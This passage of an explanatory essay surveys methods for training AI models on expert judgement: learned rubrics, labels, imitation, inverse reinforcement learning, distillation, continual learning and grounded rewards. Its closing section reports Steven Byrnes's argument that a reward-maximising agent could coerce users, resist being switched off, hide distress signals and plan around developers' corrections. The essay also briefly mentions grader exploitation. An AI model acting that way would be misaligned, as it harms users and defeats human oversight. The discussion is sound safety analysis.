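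Someone still has to decide whose work to learn from. Meta relied on the Nobel and Pulitzer prizes for stories and on Wikipedia editors' quality ratings for encyclopedia articles. To choose the papers used to develop the rubrics, the researchers had Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, rate the writing in 400 candidates and took the 13 with the highest ratings. If models' taste in writing is the problem, letting a model choose the examples may reintroduce it. But people might not choose consistently, since even professional editors disagree about which texts are slop. A different prize jury would choose different examples, which would probably lead to different criteria.

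The method also selects criteria that separate human writing from AI writing, and these may not separate good writing from bad. One instruction from Meta's first trial was to leave methods and exact results out of an abstract, though medical journals generally require both. If models put more numbers in abstracts than the human authors did, a rule against numbers would help the human abstracts win whether or not it made abstracts better.

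Li and colleagues instructed the revising model to avoid such superficial signs, and they have some evidence that it did. Under the learned criteria, the best-written papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6, while the worst-written scored only 0.37 higher. However, this evidence appears to depend on a model's ratings of which papers were well written.

Training stops when the revising model can no longer find criteria that favour the experts. That could mean that the policy writes as well as they do, or that the revising model can't detect the remaining difference. Muse Spark struggled to find any such criteria in material where two other models found some. The grader also has to be capable. Even with the learned criteria, Qwen3.5-27B as grader preferred AI stories and Wikipedia sections to the human originals. Surpassing the experts would require another source of reward, because the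 method has no standard higher than their work.

Writing suits this approach because much excellent work is public and readers can judge it by reading it. Good investment memos and research proposals are mostly private, and their quality may depend on what happens years later. A fund could use the memos behind its most profitable investments as examples, but some of those investments will have succeeded by luck.

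Grant proposals would allow a better test of whether learned criteria measure quality. Researchers could derive criteria by comparing successful proposals with AI versions, then use those criteria to rank a separate set of human proposals, some funded and some rejected. Signs of AI authorship would not help with this ranking, because humans wrote all the proposals in it. If the ranking agreed with experienced reviewers' blind judgements about as well as the reviewers agreed with one another, the criteria would capture some of what those reviewers value.

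## Learning from experts' labels and examples

Grading criteria leave out whatever nobody has managed to put into words. Experts can usually still make judgements they can't explain, so a company can collect the judgements themselves, such as labels on documents, finished reports or choices between proposals, and train a model on them.

### Labels from investors

The hedge fund Bridgewater tried this on one of its analysts' simplest jobs, sorting the documents that reach them every day. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes six tasks. Three concern relevance: whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going, and whether a research document helps answer a given question. The other three involve separating new content from repeated boilerplate in documents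 and emails. Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. For example, they would skip an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland but read one about new tariffs on China, though both concern geopolitics and finance.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Guessing would score lower, because some tasks ask for an exact place in a document. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and reframed some of the tasks. For instance, a small company's stock market flotation is relevant to finance but too minor to interest an investor who follows whole economies, so the experts had the models sort articles into three groups: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. Automatic methods for improving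 prompts did not raise accuracy further. Investors wanted at least 80% before they would rely on a system.

The researchers next trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, on labelled documents. They bought the first labels from vendors whose staff were not investors, and models trained on these labels did badly because many were wrong. Having investors check every document would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a model on the faulty labels and had it label the same documents again. Where its new label differed from the original, either the case was hard or the original label was wrong, and the researchers sent only these cases to investors.

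This saves a lot of expert time, but it can miss mistakes that the vendors' staff made consistently, because a model learns those mistakes too and its labels then match the staff's. If the staff had marked every flotation as interesting, the investors might never have seen one to correct.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leading models, plain prompt | about 50% |
| Best leading model, best prompt | 78.2% |
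| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after basic GRPO | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the final method | 84.7% |

The final model made 30% fewer mistakes than the best prompted model and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. When trained on good labels with only basic GRPO, the model still scored below its best competitor. The final method also changed the update formula, drew each batch from a single task, and used on-policy distillation with the model's best earlier version as the teacher. Removing any one of these changes brought accuracy back down to 72–75%.

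This was reward training in which the model was rewarded for agreeing with the expert. Once the investors' answers had been recorded, a program could check the model's answers against them. This avoided the main obstacle, which had been the limit on how much the investors could put into words. But the method required each answer to be a label or a position in a document. Two excellent investment memos may not share a single sentence, so a program can't grade one by comparing it with the other.

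The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the results come from the firms' own evaluation and that both firms have a commercial interest in them. Thinking Machines sells the training service that Bridgewater used. The firms also don't report how often two investors agree on a document. If they agree 85% of the time, the model is already about as good as an investor by this measure, but at 97% it is still well short.

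Some of what the model learned may be conventions specific to Bridgewater. A skilled analyst from another fund would also need time to learn what Bridgewater finds interesting, so the leading models' low scores don't necessarily show poor financial judgement. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own version of the report, says the fund is building an artificial investor to match or exceed its experts in everything they do, but sorting documents is a much more limited task than deciding what to buy.

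### Imitating finished work

For longer work, the simplest method is imitation. The trainer adjusts the model to make each token of an expert's report more probable, given the tokens before it. Nobody has to score anything, and the model can learn habits that the expert never mentioned.

Imitation has a weakness in that the model learns to predict each token from the expert's preceding text, but in use must predict it from its own, including any mistakes. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives this mismatch as one reason to train models on their own attempts.

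Suppose a model imitating an analyst has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step of a 100-step project. If it always recovers by the next step, about one step will be bad. But the analyst's own projects may contain no examples of recovering from such a mistake, and if the model never recovers, an average of 37 steps will be bad.

Finished work also leaves out much of the thinking behind it. A published proof doesn't show the approaches that failed, and an investment memo rarely mentions the companies the analyst rejected. A model can learn to imitate the form of such work without learning the search that led to it.

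### Inferring what the expert wants

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an expert's goals instead of only copying their work. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and produces behaviour, by looking for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Researchers then train a policy on that reward. A model that has inferred what a doctor is trying to achieve can assess a new drug, whereas one that has only copied the doctor's prescriptions has no example to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write that researchers often prefer this approach when a system has to outperform people.

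But people don't always act in their own best interests. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat behaviour as the result of an unknown reward function and an unknown *planner*, the person's way of turning goals into actions, including any biases. They prove that the two can't be separated using behaviour alone.

Suppose a fund manager keeps holding shares that have fallen. The manager may want profit but hate admitting mistakes, or may value loyalty to companies and act on that value perfectly. The manager may even want to lose money but be bad at it. Any reward function can explain every trade if it is paired with a suitable planner, meaning a model of how the manager turns goals into actions. Watching for longer doesn't help, because each pairing can be made to predict the same trades.

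Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the manager's goals. One very simple explanation is that the manager has no goals and just behaves this way, and another is that the manager's only goal is to do whatever the manager does. Both are simpler than a realistic account of goals and biases because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. The explanation in which the manager wants to lose money is about as simple as the realistic one, because it only reverses the goal and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the method needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which can't be learned from observation.

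Methods that learn a reward function from experts' choices often assume that people mostly choose what is best for them, with random errors. If an expert keeps making the same mistake, these methods treat the mistake as a goal. A company can reduce the problem by asking experts about their mistakes. An investor, for example, may readily admit that holding on to losing shares is a weakness. But experts may not know about all their biases or be able to put them into words.

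### A contest between writer and critic

Cai and colleagues developed RARO, a practical form of inverse reinforcement learning in which one language model acts as both writer and critic. The writer answers a question. The critic sees that answer beside an expert's and has to pick out the expert's or declare a tie. The critic receives a reward for being right, and the writer receives one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Both can receive part of the reward for a tie. As the writer improves, the critic has to find subtler differences.

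Allowing the critic to declare a tie keeps its feedback useful near the end of training. If it had to choose between two equally good answers, it could only guess, and the writer's rewards would be random. Meta's RL-XAR also compares expert work with a model's, but it writes the differences down as criteria, whereas RARO leaves its standard implicit in the critic.

The researchers tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and on general mathematics and poetry. GPT-5 judged the model's poems against poems by experts. The Countdown model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the mathematics and poetry models each had 7 billion.

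| Training | Countdown | Mathematics | Wins against expert poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Imitation | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | No checker exists |

RARO produced 94% of the gain from training with a checker on Countdown and 60% on mathematics. Unlike the imitating model, the model trained with RARO learned to search on Countdown, trying combinations and backtracking when a total was too high. The RARO model's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 61.3% as its token limit rose from 256 to 4,096, while the imitating model's stayed at 40.7%.

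The poetry result is more relevant to judgement tasks, but it is weaker. A writer as good as the experts would win about half the comparisons if there were no ties, but RARO won a quarter. The experts' answers in mathematics are also correct, so the critic has a firmer standard there than in poetry.

A critic may also learn to recognise experts by their style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this happens when a trainer labels all expert solutions good and all the model's solutions bad. The paper instead counts a model's solution as good if it reaches the expert's answer, and adds deliberately corrupted expert solutions to the bad examples. This works when a program can compare final answers. For investment memos, someone would have to decide which of the model's attempts were good, which is the judgement the critic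 was supposed to learn.

RARO's goal also limits how much the writer can improve on the expert's work. The writer gets the most reward when the critic classifies its work as the expert's. If the writer found a better approach that no expert would use, the critic could learn to recognise that approach and stop rewarding it.

### Research taste from the public record

Some expert decisions are already public, such as which papers researchers cite and which ones editors publish. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and period. They trained models to predict from titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations, rewarding correct predictions. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. Its accuracy at predicting which of two conference papers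 had higher review scores also rose, from 76.8% to 88.5%, although it was trained only on citations.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller citation model as the reward for training another model to propose research ideas. By majority vote, three leading language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. However, when the reward came from a judge that had not been trained on citations, the resulting model still won 73.0% of comparisons with the untrained version. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on citations. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so it is unclear whether the ideas were any good.

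Citations measure how much attention other researchers pay to a paper. A paper may be cited because it is original, but also because its topic is fashionable or its authors are well known. Tong and colleagues found that most of the gain in accuracy remained when they matched papers by author and institution, or by topic. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan object in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) that comparing papers with different goals still lets a model rely on surface cues, such as the wording of results in an abstract.

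Kale and colleagues therefore removed the results and gave their reward model only a research goal and an idea for achieving it. The model chose the correct citation band out of five for 48.0% of ideas, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. They then trained another model to generate ideas and compared each idea with a published one for the same goal. A majority vote rated 30.66% of this model's ideas as impactful before training, 26.61% after it was trained to imitate published ideas, and 51.66% after further training with the reward model. The imitation data contained about as many rarely cited papers as highly cited ones, so imitation did not teach the model to favour the highly cited ones.

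In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) argue that citations are a poor guide to editorial judgement because they accumulate over years and depend partly on the journal and the authors' connections. They trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a paper, using only its research question and theory. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management research, their best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of journal editors and board members and an average of 31.1% for eleven leading AI models.

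This doesn't show that the model judges research better than editors do. The model had studied 4,479 labelled examples, and the editors received no such training for the test. Editors also normally see a paper's methods and results, which the researchers had removed. The tier is also only partly an editorial verdict, because authors decide where to submit.

In a second test, Gong and colleagues asked models which of two ideas had appeared in a higher tier. Three leading models without this training were right 74–79% of the time, and a trained one was right 84.3% of the time. Since the untrained models could already rank ideas fairly well, much of the gain on the first test probably came from learning where the field draws the lines between tiers. Those lines change over time. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent papers and put far too many in the top tier, while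 the same model trained on newer papers scored 58.3%.

Gong and colleagues also tried reward training in which the model reasoned in writing before choosing a tier. It scored only 40.3%, while all four models that learned to output the label directly scored at least 55%. They suggest that tacit judgement may get worse when a model has to spell it out. They tested only one version of reward training, though, and Bridgewater's results show that rewards can teach expert labels well. Imitation also has an advantage here because the answer is only one word, so there is little chance that mistakes in the model's own earlier text could mislead it.

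A model trained on any of these records learns what a research community has rewarded so far, so it may undervalue original ideas. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers attract few citations at first but become influential later.

*TIGER* uses individual researchers' ratings instead. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, and a separate reward model was trained on each researcher's ratings. The models correctly predicted 76.6% of one researcher's preferences between pairs of ideas and 80.0% of the other's. Each model was also right about 75% of the time when predicting the other researcher's preferences, so the two researchers' tastes had much in common.

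Taste alone was a poor reward. The full system also penalised ideas that were unoriginal, impractical or unfaithful to earlier research. In a test where a language model served as the researcher, a version without these penalties won only 7 of 76 comparisons with the full system. The two human researchers compared their trained models' ideas with those of GPT-4.1, which is much older than today's best models. They preferred their trained models' ideas in 36 of 60 comparisons, a margin that chance could explain.

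### How many labels a model needs

Expert labels are expensive, so it matters how efficiently a model can learn from them. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having an AI agent write instructions that a second model uses to write poems. A third model scores the poems against a rubric that the agent can't see. Each score uses one label from a fixed budget, and the agent can revise its instructions until the budget runs out. The researchers then test the final instructions on new topics.

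They measured progress on a scale where 0 is the score without guidance and 1 is the score when the agent can read the rubric:

progress = (score − score without guidance) ÷ (score with the rubric − score without guidance)

Across five judges, agents generally did better with larger label budgets. In one run, Claude Fable 5 had 1,000 labels to learn the preferences of a judge modelled on the poet John Milton. It tried different styles and found that high Romantic verse scored 4.1 and contemporary free verse 3.0. It then looked for features that the best poems shared, added them to its instructions, and removed some to check that they mattered. It closed 91% of the gap and stopped after 478 labels. Fable 5 did better than the other agents with small budgets but gained nothing from the largest one.

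The agent chose which poems to have scored, as a scientist chooses experiments. Bridgewater similarly used investors' time only on contested cases. Choosing what to label in this way may avoid some of the steeply diminishing returns that Aouad and colleagues calculated for comparisons collected without regard to earlier answers.

Human experts are likely to be harder to learn from than these judges. Each hidden judge had a written list of features and gave partial credit for each, so the score rose whenever the agent discovered one. An expert may value a feature only in combination with others, and may score the same poem differently at different times. The agent also had only to find a good prompt, which is easier than acquiring a skill that the model writing the poems lacks.

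Even so, a few hundred to a few thousand labels seem to be enough to learn a lot about some preferences. *TIGER* used 2,000 ratings per researcher, and Gong and colleagues used between about 2,100 and 5,600 examples per field. At two minutes each, 2,000 ratings take an expert 67 hours, which many companies could afford. If each label requires an hour of reading a long research proposal, 2,000 labels take about a year of full-time work. If each label requires waiting to see how a project turns out, the wait becomes a bigger problem than the number of labels.

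### Whether a pupil can surpass its teachers

A model that learns only from experts can become more accurate than they are. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), 29 clinical psychologists judged from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, giving every test score a fixed weight. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the formulas, yet 25 of the 29 formulas predicted those diagnoses better than the clinicians they were based on. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the clinicians.

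The formulas did better because they were consistent, but they also missed some of the clinicians' skill. Goldberg's analysis separates the two effects:

formula's accuracy = G × E

clinician's accuracy = G × E × S + skill the formula misses

G measures how closely the clinician's formula agrees with the best possible formula of the same kind. E measures how well that best formula predicts the diagnosis, and S measures how closely the clinician's judgements follow the clinician's own formula. On average, G was 0.68, E was 0.46 and S was 0.77. The accuracy of the clinician's formula was 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The clinicians' departures from their formulas reduced this to 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24, and their skill at spotting patterns that fixed weights can't express added only about 0.05.

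The method also worked with few examples. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to about 86 patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas still beat 72% of the clinicians. Averaging the judgements of all 29 clinicians worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a formula to that average did not improve the result further, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

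Language models can benefit in a similar way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) trained one chess model on games by players rated no higher than 1000 and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of around 1500, but only when they nearly always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability. Choosing moves this way amounts to taking a vote among the players in the training data. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% are evenly divided among six bad ones. Each bad move gets only 10% of the votes, so the model plays the best move every time.

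If 60% of players make the same mistake, the model makes it every time and does worse than the average player. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data was less varied, so the players' errors didn't cancel out as well. They also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

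The same limit applies to judgement tasks. In the earlier example of insurance underwriters, a model that always gave the average quote would still be $300 too high. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions, a model of their judgements will reproduce them.

Correcting mistakes that experts share requires information from outside their judgements. In Goldberg's study, a simple statistical formula for predicting the actual diagnosis reached a correlation of 0.44. This was 0.16 higher than the average clinician's, about five times the gain from consistently copying the clinicians' judgements.

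## Learning from feedback and experience on the job

Junior doctors and analysts learn by copying their seniors, but they also do the work themselves, hear what was wrong with it and see how it turns out. Several groups of researchers want models to learn judgement the same way. Some of their proposals replace the single score at the end of an attempt with more detailed correction. Others let a model keep learning after release, or reward it for the real-world results of its actions.

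### A teacher that rates every token

In *on-policy distillation*, the model being trained (the student) makes its own attempts, and another model (the teacher) rates every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who rates each of the beginner's own moves, from blunder to brilliant.

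One step of training works like this:

1. The student writes an answer, and the training program records the probability the student gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads the answer without writing one of its own. For each token, it calculates how likely it would have been to write the same thing at that point.
3. The program compares the two probabilities: signal = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
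4. The update makes tokens with a positive signal more probable and tokens with a negative signal less probable.

Suppose the student writes "therefore" after giving it a probability of 50%, and the teacher gives it only 5%. The signal is log 0.05 − log 0.5 = −2.30, so training discourages the word. If the student gave the next token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 80%, the signal is +0.69. When the two probabilities are equal, the signal is zero.

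An answer of a thousand tokens therefore gets a thousand signals, whereas GRPO would give it one score and credit or blame every token equally. The signals also help locate mistakes. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the student had to say how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher penalised the phrases that led the student towards arithmetic, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from what came before.

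Thinking Machines tried on-policy distillation on a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to imitate 400,000 worked solutions and scored 60% on the 2024 AIME. Its score rose to about 70% in 150 steps. The company estimated that reaching that score through further imitation would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation. The Qwen team had reported a similar reduction in computation. Reinforcement learning raised their model's score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 processor-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from the same starting score to 74.4% in 1,800.

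Neither comparison includes the computation used to train the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with rewards and then used it to teach a copy of its untrained self. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, while reward training had taken 70. Thinking Machines concludes that reward training uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that distillation can skip this search because the teacher has already done it. A company that wants to distil expert judgement therefore needs a teacher model that already has that judgement.

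Thinking Machines also calls the signal "unhackable", because the student can do well only by writing what the teacher would probably write. This protects against a student that finds gaps in a grader, but the student will still copy a bad teacher's mistakes.

### A model as its own teacher

In *self-distillation*, the teacher and the student are the same model, but only the teacher is given extra information, such as an expert's answer, a correction or the record of a long working session. Training makes the student behave more as it would if it had this information.

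In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's response to each question and asked it to answer in its own way. They trained one model on three skills in turn: choosing software tools, answering science questions and answering medical questions. The model kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones, but a model trained by imitation got worse at each skill once it moved on to the next. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In its mathematical model, imitation drives the probability of old solutions towards zero when they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation changes only a small part of what the student knows.

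Shenfeld and colleagues also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. It got every detail right on 89% of questions, compared with 80% for a model trained by imitation. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%.

Their most useful result for expert work concerns records that contain conclusions without the reasoning behind them. When they trained a reasoning model on medical answers of this kind, imitation lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, apparently because the model learned to give short answers after less thinking. Self-distillation raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%.

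Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from an example it has just read. On science questions, it did worse than imitation with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat imitation by about four points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by seven with a 14-billion-parameter model. Today's leading models are much larger, so they may gain more. But self-distillation can't teach a model what makes an investment memo excellent if the model doesn't pick that up from reading the memo.

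### Written comments instead of scores

Editors rarely return a draft with only a mark out of ten. They write comments, which contain far more information than a pass or fail. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turn such comments into training signals. The model attempts a task and receives a comment. It then rereads its attempt with the comment in view and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token:

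signal = log(probability with the comment) − log(probability without it)

In one example, the researchers asked a model to write a program that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model's program included n, and the comment on it was "Don't include n." When the model was shown this comment, the probabilities it assigned to its program fell at the part that included n and stayed much the same elsewhere. Nobody had to point to the faulty line or supply a corrected program.

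Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on competitive programming, where the comments were error messages and reports of failed tests. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 48.8% when trained with the method, compared with 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO, and it needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score.

Comments can also help when every attempt fails, a case where GRPO learns nothing. The researchers picked problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, and trained the model on each problem separately. Training cut the number of attempts needed to find a solution by about two thirds.

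Some of their other tasks, in science and tool use, gave only a pass or fail, so the researchers showed the teacher one of the model's successful attempts instead of a comment. Average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO did better in biology after five hours of training.

A related method, from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), has the model revise its answer after reading a comment, then trains it to produce answers like the revised one on the first attempt.

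These results don't yet show that models can learn judgement from experts' comments. Software generated the comments in the programming test, and GPT-4o wrote them in *MulFeRL* (2026), another experiment with written feedback. An error message identifies a specific fault, whereas an experienced investor may say only that a memo is unconvincing, leaving the model to work out why.

Like rubrics, comments leave out whatever the expert can't put into words. But people often find it easier to say what is wrong with a particular draft than to write general criteria. A publisher could test how much comments help by having editors both mark and comment on the same 500 drafts, then training one copy of a model on the marks and another on the comments. Other editors would then compare the two models' work blind.

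### When knowing the answer does harm

Self-distillation can also make a model worse. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried it on five models that reason at length before answering. The teacher saw a full solution to each training problem. All five models did worse on competition mathematics after this training. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%, while another model lost less than one percentage point.

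To find the cause, the researchers gave the smallest model a larger teacher. The student's accuracy rose to 39.2% when this teacher had no access to the solutions, but fell to 35.0% when it did. So the damage came from the teacher's access to the solutions, and on-policy distillation without it helped.

A model that doesn't know the answer benefits from words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often begin a check or a new approach. A teacher that has seen the solution doesn't need these words and gives them a low probability, so training discourages them. The trained models checked their work and backtracked from mistakes less often. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did about as well as before or better, because their reasoning was shorter. They did worse than before when the limit was above 30,000 tokens.

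Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm. One model's accuracy stayed almost exactly the same when the student's written reasoning was switched off during training and back on for the test. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a small model trained this way gained 4.1 points on the 2025 AIME. Reasoning models don't always suffer, as the gain Shenfeld and colleagues found in medicine also shows. Their model's answers became about 9% shorter, but medical questions may require less backtracking than competition mathematics.

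The same problem could affect judgement tasks when the teacher is given the outcome of a decision. For example, if the teacher is told that a start-up failed, it may give a low probability to a fair account of the company's strengths in a memo written before anyone invested, although a good investor would have included one. The student would learn to be confident without the information that justified it. Showing the teacher an expert's criticism of the memo's reasoning, without the outcome, might avoid this.

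### Updating models from their work

A released model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. In the essay on learning on the job, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies are therefore wasting their most valuable data. Only use in a real organisation produces data on its habits and on the mistakes the model tends to make there. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but never an internship.

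Patel imagines a different arrangement by the end of 2027, in which a model works with someone for a week and then receives a thumbs up or thumbs down from them. After a thumbs up, the company distils what the model learned that week into its parameters. Self-distillation would suit this, using the model with the week's history still in its context as the teacher. The updated model could take on slightly less familiar work the next week, gradually moving beyond the checkable tasks it started with.

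The main obstacle is that one workplace produces too little data. A week of work may teach a person a lot, but current methods of changing a model's parameters need many more examples. Cursor, which makes programming software, does update a model from use, but that model learns only to predict which suggested edits programmers will accept, and it learns from more than 400 million requests a day. A law firm doesn't have nearly that much data. Patel hasn't seen a company successfully teach a model different things for different users this way.

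Companies are starting to try to build AI that learns on the job. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* (2026) describes Trajectory, whose customers include the legal AI company Harvey. Trajectory updates its models once a week, and they don't change between updates.

A good teacher model can partly make up for a shortage of data. Thinking Machines trained a student model on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem, and the student came close to the teacher's AIME score. However, the teacher could already solve such problems, whereas a model in its first week at a law firm has no teacher with knowledge of the firm.

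Training on new knowledge can also weaken a model's existing skills. When Thinking Machines trained a model on the company's internal documents, its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data gave scores of 36% and 79%, respectively. Thinking Machines then used the original model as a teacher to restore the lost behaviour, and the scores rose to 41% and 83%. Alternating between training on new material and restoring lost behaviour might let a model keep learning for a long time.

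Patel's more speculative answer to the shortage of data is what he calls "dreaming". The model would build simulations of the workplace it had seen and practise in them, as EfficientZero did with Atari games. At the end of a session, a user could have it use a large amount of computation to rehearse for that user's work. After a week at a law firm, it might practise negotiating against imitations of the firm's usual opponents. As with simulated customers, the usefulness of the practice would depend on how accurate the imitations were.

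### Remembering instead of retraining

Some researchers think models may not need to update their parameters at work at all. Patel doubts this but presents the case for it. Employers often say new staff take six months to become productive. If a model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, could hold a record of six months' work, the model could learn the job from its own history. Models need far fewer examples to learn something in context than in training, so the shortage of data at one workplace would matter much less.

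One of Shenfeld's results gives this view some support. A model that received the right article with each question about the 2025 disasters answered 91% of the questions with every detail correct, slightly more than the 89% for the model that had learned the facts by self-distillation. But the experiment always supplied the right article, and learning how a firm works usually takes more than finding one document.

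Memory is another difficulty. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, uses 320 kilobytes of memory for every token in its context. An employee who reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would process 6.25 million over 125 working days. Keeping all of them in context would take about 2 terabytes of memory for one copy of the model. Newer designs store context more compactly, and Patel expects context windows to hold a full week of work by the end of 2027.

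Patel also argues that keeping everything is a poor way to learn. People forget most of what happens at work and retain a few general lessons, and this compression helps them apply the lessons elsewhere. A lesson that stays in one model's context also can't help the copies working for other people. These are good reasons for a company that serves millions of users to update its model's parameters. They matter less to a firm that wants one model to know its own business. Such a firm might do well with a long context.

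A model can draw the wrong lesson from experience, whether it remembers an episode or trains on it. If a client accepts a bad contract without complaint, the model may conclude that the contract was good.

### Rewards from effects in the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton object to rewards based on human "prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing what it leads to. A model trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They propose *grounded* rewards, which measure an action's consequences. People can still provide these rewards. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that it will taste good is prejudging it, but someone who eats the cake and reports on the taste provides a grounded reward.

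Silver and Sutton use the history of physics to argue that grounded rewards could expose mistakes that today's experts share. A model trained on expert reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained physical problems in Newton's terms. Copying those experts more accurately would not have led it to quantum mechanics, because physicists needed experiments to discover where the old theory failed.

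Different users want different things, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts. A neural network would take in what the user says and measurements from the world, and output the reward as a single number. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination, so a little human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

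They also expect agents to work in one continuous stream of experience for months or years. An agent would learn a *world model*, which predicts the effects of its actions, and use it to plan before the results arrive. The model might predict, for instance, how a user's sleep would change if the agent recommended a gym.

This only partly answers premise 2, that real outcomes come too late and too rarely. Sleep and heart rate provide a reward every day, but it may take ten years to learn whether a research programme was worthwhile. The rewards that arrive soonest are often the furthest from what the expert cares about. A laboratory can count papers and citations early, for example, but these are proxies, and training on them brings back the problem in premise 4.

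*Era of Experience*, an article from March 2026, reports that Silver has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with about a billion dollars in initial funding. *Experience Is More Than Reward* accepts that AI needs signals from real events but objects that Silver and Sutton leave out learning from others through language, one of the main ways people learn. Methods that train on written comments could supply some of this learning.

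### Who chooses the measurements

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful agents will learn mainly from experience, but he objects that they have left the hardest problem unsolved, choosing a reward that makes an agent want what people want. An agent rewarded for a user's fitness measurements could in principle score best by forcing the user to exercise and stopping anyone from switching it off. If the programmers added a penalty for signs of distress, the agent would have a reason to suppress those signs.

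Byrnes thinks letting the user adjust the reward doesn't solve this, because the network can only choose among combinations of the available measurements. If a very capable agent would do something terrible in pursuit of any of those combinations, choosing cleverly among them won't help.

At present, developers watch what a system does and change the reward when it misbehaves. For example, they could make the racing boat follow its course by rewarding it for passing markers along the way. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for some time, but to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan to avoid it. He thinks today's language models are less worrying because most of their behaviour still comes from human writing. He believes that a suitable reward function probably exists, since some very capable people are also kind, but that nobody knows how to write it.

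This argument is mainly about danger, since an agent could have excellent judgement about how to raise a number and still be disastrous to use. But a milder form of the problem affects ordinary professional work. If a hospital rewarded a model for shorter stays, the model might advise sending patients home too early. Adding readmissions to the reward would help, but somebody has to know that readmissions matter and how much weight to give them. Grounded rewards therefore still rely on expert judgement, though experts would use it to choose a few measurements instead of grading millions of attempts.

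### Sutton and Javed's programme

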